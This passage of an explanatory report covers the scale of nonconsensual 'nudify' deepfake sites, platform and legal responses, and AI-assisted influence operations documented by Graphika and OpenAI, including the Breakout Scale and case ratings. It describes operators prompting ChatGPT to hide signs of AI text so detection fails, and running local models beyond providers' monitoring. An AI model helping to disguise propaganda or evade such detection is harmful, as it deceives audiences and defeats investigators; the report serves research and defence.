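It is less clear how many customers the covert promotion brings in. ISD analysed 161 million visits to the ten most popular sites between December 2025 and February 2026. Only 1.3 million, or 0.8%, came from X, and 3.6% came from all social media, including X. Search engines supplied 25%, so the planted files were aimed at a much bigger source of visits. More than half of the visits were direct, such as when someone types in the address. Some of those visitors may first have seen the name in a post on X, but the data don't cover this.

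### How large is the trade?

Estimates of the audience differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Graphika's 2023 report counted 24 million unique visitors. *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* (Puglielli and Craanen, 2025), an earlier ISD study, found 31 sites with a combined 20.7 million visits in May 2025. Someone who opens a site on five days in a month makes five visits but counts as one unique visitor, so the lower figure doesn't show that the audience shrank.

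| Source | Period | Sites | Measure | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakatos | September 2023 | 34 providers | Unique visitors | Over 24 million |
| Puglielli and Craanen | May 2025 | 31 | Visits | 20.7 million |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Visits | Over 10 million |
| ISD | December 2025 to February 2026 | 10 most popular | Visits | About 54 million |
| ISD | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | Unique visitors | 40.1 million |
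| Mantzarlis | October 2026 | 10 most visited | Visits | Over 38 million |

In the two ISD figures from last winter, ten sites received more visits than all 181 had unique visitors, so the choice of measure matters. The number of unique visitors can also exceed the number of people, because someone who uses three sites counts three times if researchers add up the totals for each site. Puglielli and Craanen add to the confusion by writing "unique visits" in their key findings and "monthly visits" in their description of the method.

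Because each unique visitor makes at least one visit, the 31 sites in the 2025 study had at most 20.7 million unique visitors, fewer than Graphika's 34 providers had. The two lists contained different sites, so this difference does not show that the trade had shrunk.

The best comparison with Graphika's baseline is the 40.1 million unique visitors in ISD's 2026 report, a figure that also comes from Similarweb. ISD concluded that the market appears to have grown since 2023. This is probably right, but the figures exaggerate the growth because ISD searched more widely and included face-swapping and image-editing tools that people can misuse. Similarweb's numbers are also estimates from a model, and ISD advises readers to treat them as a guide to scale.

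### What platforms and lawmakers have done

Platforms have acted mostly after public criticism. xAI, the company that makes Grok, limited image generation to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added safeguards against undressing people five days later. ISD found that Grok then appeared to stop fulfilling requests to undress people, although X users still posted over 15,000 requests to alter pictures of women in March. ISD's searches of Apple's and Google's app stores that month found numerous nudify apps. The same searches found none in June, but general photo-editing apps that people can misuse are harder to find by keyword.

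The United States has concentrated on removing images, which does not stop nudify services from making them. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a victim's request, and the Federal Trade Commission's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how victims can complain to the agency if a platform misses the deadline. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

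Minnesota went further and banned the technology itself. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the law. Masnick, who writes about technology law on the website Techdirt, condemned both the apps and xAI's conduct, but argued that the law was far too broad and violated the First Amendment.

Since February 2026, it has been a crime in Britain to create such images of adults without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, also criminalises supplying nudify tools and sets a 48-hour deadline for removing reported images. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Targeted and Ignored* that the European Union has no fixed deadline for removal. They found 46 female members of the European Parliament, about one in six, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. For most, the link was indirect, such as a page that placed their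 biography beside a nudify tool. Eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online.

The EU has instead banned the tools, effective 2 December 2026. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits offering an AI system meant to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers general-purpose systems if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

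On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited sites from Germany and Italy. Their main safeguard was checkboxes and warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent. This is unlikely to be enough, because the regulation's preamble calls for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and a checkbox records only the uploader's claim. A first-day audit cannot show whether enforcement will work. Enforcement had hardly begun in some places, and Austria had not yet named a responsible authority, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

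Fines may be hard to collect. ISD identified 14 companies behind the sites it studied, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none was registered in a single country with transparent ownership. Shultz and colleagues therefore want legal duties for the businesses that nudify services depend on, including app stores, payment firms and web hosts. There are relatively few such businesses. Cloudflare alone delivered or protected 104 of the 181 sites ISD studied, though ISD found no sign that Cloudflare knew what the sites were. ISD warns that operators can quickly switch suppliers, so several suppliers would have to act together.

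Shutting down every website would still leave the open-source models in circulation, and ISD found users of the forum 4chan sharing guides to running them at home. But if Lakatos is right that the services grew because they spared customers this work, closing them would still deter many people.

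## What do its leaders say about AI and disinformation, and does the evidence agree?

Ben Nimmo, Graphika's former head of investigations, has argued since 2024 that AI makes influence operations cheaper to run but does not win them an audience. Most of the cases that Graphika and OpenAI have published support his argument. Several operations from 2026 fit it less well, because their operators used AI and also got material into established news outlets.

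### What Nimmo, François and Kelly have argued

In May 2024, three months after moving to OpenAI, Nimmo said that AI let operators produce more material and translate it better, but did not solve their main problem of getting it in front of people in a way that seemed credible (Michigan Public, 2024). LAist, which ran the same story, also quoted his warning that operations that had failed for years could suddenly break out if nobody was looking for them.

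His later comments describe more kinds of operation, with AI still in a supporting role. In February 2025 he discussed a Chinese operation that had translated long articles into Spanish and published them on Latin American news sites, sometimes as sponsored content. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that OpenAI knew of no earlier Chinese operation that had done this. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that he said in October that hostile users of ChatGPT were mostly improving existing tactics and rarely inventing new ones.

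François's 2019 ABC framework gives a reason to doubt that better text or pictures alone would transform a campaign, since the people behind it and how they spread its content also matter. The framework predates ChatGPT by three years and makes no forecast about AI.

In October 2026, Kelly tested a viral claim about Russian bots in Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. He warned that people can easily present a change in one measurement as evidence of something else. Graphika, now under McCord, also has a commercial interest in AI. It sells an AI product called "Decision Agents" alongside its investigations, and a banner above Kelly's post advertised it.

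### How the Breakout Scale works

In 2020, while at Graphika, Nimmo published *The Breakout Scale*, a way to compare operations by how far their material has spread. It uses evidence that outside researchers can observe, so they can rate an operation as soon as they find it.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
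| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes Dark Clark, an operation that Russians ran mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its social media posts alone would have put it in one of the lower categories. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one TikTok video falsely accused Ecuador's government of using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

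The operators also placed stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism in Peruvian and Polish media, which meets the test for Category Four. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of the stories. In Bolivia, the government had to deny a fake recording in which a water company employee said the company was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first operation at that level it had reported disrupting, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

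One of the operators' claims might even have justified Category Six because it involved a concrete action. They had posed as education officials in Lima and instructed schools to hold events about Ukraine, and they told their superiors that some schools had done so. But Lautman adds that OpenAI caught the operators exaggerating successes in their reports and taking credit for events they had not caused.

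A higher category does not necessarily mean a larger audience. In its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, OpenAI rated Trolling Stone, an operation that defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, at the low end of Category Four. Its Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, but regional news outlets had published some of its articles. Another operation, Fish Food, was linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI rated it lower, at the top of Category Three, because mainstream outlets ignored it.

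### What OpenAI can see and Graphika cannot

Graphika's analysts start from public posts. OpenAI's investigators can also read what operators type into ChatGPT, including drafts, managers' instructions and reports to superiors. Nimmo said OpenAI could not have connected the Latin American operation's tweets with its articles without seeing how the operation used AI. Another group of Chinese propagandists had ChatGPT write performance reviews of their work, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

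The February 2026 report gives a fuller example. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's documents described an effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics.

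OpenAI then searched online for a hashtag that the status report mentioned. It found the hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, but hardly anyone had noticed it. The YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. An analyst who saw only the public posts would have found a failed hashtag and little sign of the organisation behind it, while one who saw only the documents would have overestimated the campaign.

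Graphika and OpenAI can each see only part of an influence operation. The posts about Takaichi did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, and the user's documents mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can run on their own computers without sending prompts to any AI company. Graphika can study the resulting posts, but the posts often don't reveal which model produced them.

Operators also divide their work between commercial services. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), a Russian operation made videos with other companies' AI tools and posted them on YouTube. AI companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. Axios reports that OpenAI confirmed it and Anthropic had caught the same group. When operators run models locally, the sites where the posts appear have to detect them, including small sites with no investigators. The free safety software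 from ROOST, François's non-profit, would probably be most useful to these small sites.

OpenAI also has a stake in some of the debates it investigates. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that were likely in China. One produced posts and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other attacked US tariffs and technology policy, and was linked to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's business depends on data centres, and the company was a target of the second campaign.

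The operators attached their posts to genuine news stories about power prices, but a reader could still come away associating opposition to data centres with Beijing. OpenAI did provide evidence against this reading by calling the debate legitimate, rating the activity Category One and finding that most posts had little or no observable engagement. Its interests are more likely to have affected its choice of subject, since it published a separate report on an operation that reached almost nobody.

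Critics have accused OpenAI's political allies of similar methods. In April 2026, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* described an AI-generated news site that attacked critics of the AI industry. The article reported links between the site and a firm central to OpenAI's political operation. According to its headline, OpenAI's super PAC "appears" to fund the site. The allegation does not concern Nimmo's team.

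### Does AI help operations find an audience?

In the Fish Food case, a ChatGPT user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. By X's count, the most popular tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably explained the difference better than the use of AI.

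This is good evidence that distribution matters, although follower numbers do not account for the whole gap. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, but its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The comparison also cannot show whether AI helped, because AI wrote all six tweets. To find out, someone would have to compare AI-written and human-written messages posted from the same accounts.

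The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October 2026 report, Bogus Bylines, found a better way to distribute its material. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran in roughly a dozen outlets. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

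The articles therefore had a much larger potential audience than the fake accounts, but that figure does not measure how many people read them. Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. The case also complicates Nimmo's 2024 distinction between producing content and distributing it. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write their pitches to editors, so AI helped with distribution too.

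Dark Clark relied more on people. Its operators used the invented name Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research body on relations between India and Latin America. They hired local researchers, who wrote much of the center's published material and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to help with forged documents, scripts for fake recordings and office work. According to Antoniuk, OpenAI wrote that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

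Some evidence nonetheless suggests that operations using AI are becoming more capable. Johnson writes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two, but several of OpenAI's 2026 ratings were higher. One was for a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The campaign promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. The institute's website listed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Most of the campaign's posts got few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

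| Operation | Reported in 2026 | Likely origin | Furthest spread | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone | February | Several countries | Argentine news sites | Low Four |
| No Bell | February | Russia | African news sites | Low Four |
| Fish Food | February | Russia | Many accounts on X and Telegram | High Three |
| Data centre and tariff campaigns | June | China | X | One |
| International Burke Institute | August | Russia | Several platforms | Low Three |
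| Dark Clark | October | Russia | Public figures and officials | Five |
| Bogus Bylines | October | Iran | News outlets | Four |

Six of these seven ratings are Category Three or higher. That is not enough to establish a trend, because OpenAI chooses which operations to publish and may prefer the more interesting ones. It also doesn't show that AI was responsible, since propagandists placed stories in newspapers long before chatbots existed.

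Some operators have also become more careful. Graphika has often recognised AI text by leftover prompts and stock phrases. The operator behind No Bell, which published articles in Africa under the name of a fictitious academic, asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes told it not to use em-dashes. Even so, a Ghanaian website published one article that was garbled because someone had deleted the em-dashes. If more operators succeed in hiding signs of AI, investigators who look for careless mistakes will find a shrinking share of the AI text in circulation.

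### The midterm campaign and the Yandex rumour

A Russia-aligned campaign before the 2026 US midterm elections shows how much operators can do with ordinary video editing. Between 7 and 14 September, accounts on X posted videos and altered newspaper pages that accused German and American politicians of corruption and electoral fraud, according to a Graphika report published a week later. The American targets were Democrats, including Senator Jon Ossoff and the Senate candidates Sherrod Brown and Roy Cooper. Other videos imitated the BBC, CNN and Politico.

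Some clips seemed to show Julia Roberts and Sarah Jessica Parker promoting the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals. Graphika described the footage as authentic with false text added on top, so the clips were not deepfakes and could have been made without generative AI.

Graphika attributed the material with high confidence to Operation Overload and the Foundation to Battle Injustice. It had previously seen Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, use AI-generated voices. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, had set up the foundation. Graphika based the judgement on the features of the posts and videos and on how the accounts spread them. Several videos claimed that Democrats were planning to blame Russia falsely for interfering in the election, which would give anyone who believed it a reason to dismiss reports like Graphika's.

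Exaggerated claims about Russian activity spread too. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting in communities supporting Donald Trump, the German party AfD and Reform UK. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views in total. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, shared a chart that seemed to show activity around the AfD collapsing, and the French newspaper *Le Parisien* repeated his claim. If a covert operation had planted the rumour, his post alone could have put it in Category Five.

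The chart people cited most often, from the internet company Cloudflare, showed Yandex's automated web traffic falling to 0.4% of its recent high. Most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and it is unrelated to social media accounts.

Kelly compared the claims with Graphika's maps. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD communities published 40,365 posts. A week earlier, 1,037 accounts had published 42,040. The 4% fall was well within the normal range, since the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% in the previous 11 weeks. The loss of a few bots could go unnoticed in a total that varies this much, but Graphika also found that none of the communities named in the posts had lost their active accounts or heaviest posters.

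That is strong evidence against the sudden silence the posts described. It does not rule out Russian-run accounts in these communities, because an operator in Russia might not depend on Yandex.

### Why reach does not measure persuasion

Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale lets analysts compare operations without measuring whether anyone changed their behaviour. The scale is therefore practical, but it doesn't show whether an operation worked. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, argues that researchers can judge influence only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done otherwise.

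Suppose that before a false video comes out, 58% of the people who will see it distrust the candidate in it, compared with 44% of those who won't. After the election, the figures are 60% and 45%. Distrust has risen by two percentage points among viewers and one point among everyone else, so the video's estimated effect is one point, rather than the 15 points suggested by the later figures alone. This estimate assumes that opinion in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

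The video's view count would be the same whether its effect was one point or 15. To make the better estimate, researchers need to know who saw the video and what those people thought beforehand, which they can rarely learn from public posts. Without that information, the claim that AI seldom makes propaganda more persuasive is also hard to assess. Graphika and OpenAI have good evidence that many operations reached few people, but researchers can infer little from this about how AI content affects the people it does reach.

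Some operations do not need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the Breakout Scale suits campaigns meant to go viral but misses those that work through personal relationships or by joining communities. It cites an April 2025 case in which Anthropic found a business using Anthropic's model, Claude, to run fake political personas for clients. Anthropic expected such services to become more common as AI made them easier to set up.

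Harassment can also work without an audience. The Chinese user in OpenAI's February report described a campaign against Hui Bo, a critic on X. According to the user, operators provoked Hui into arguments, filed thousands of complaints about his replies and created dozens of accounts imitating his. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. But by 29 November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and people who searched for him found the imitations instead.
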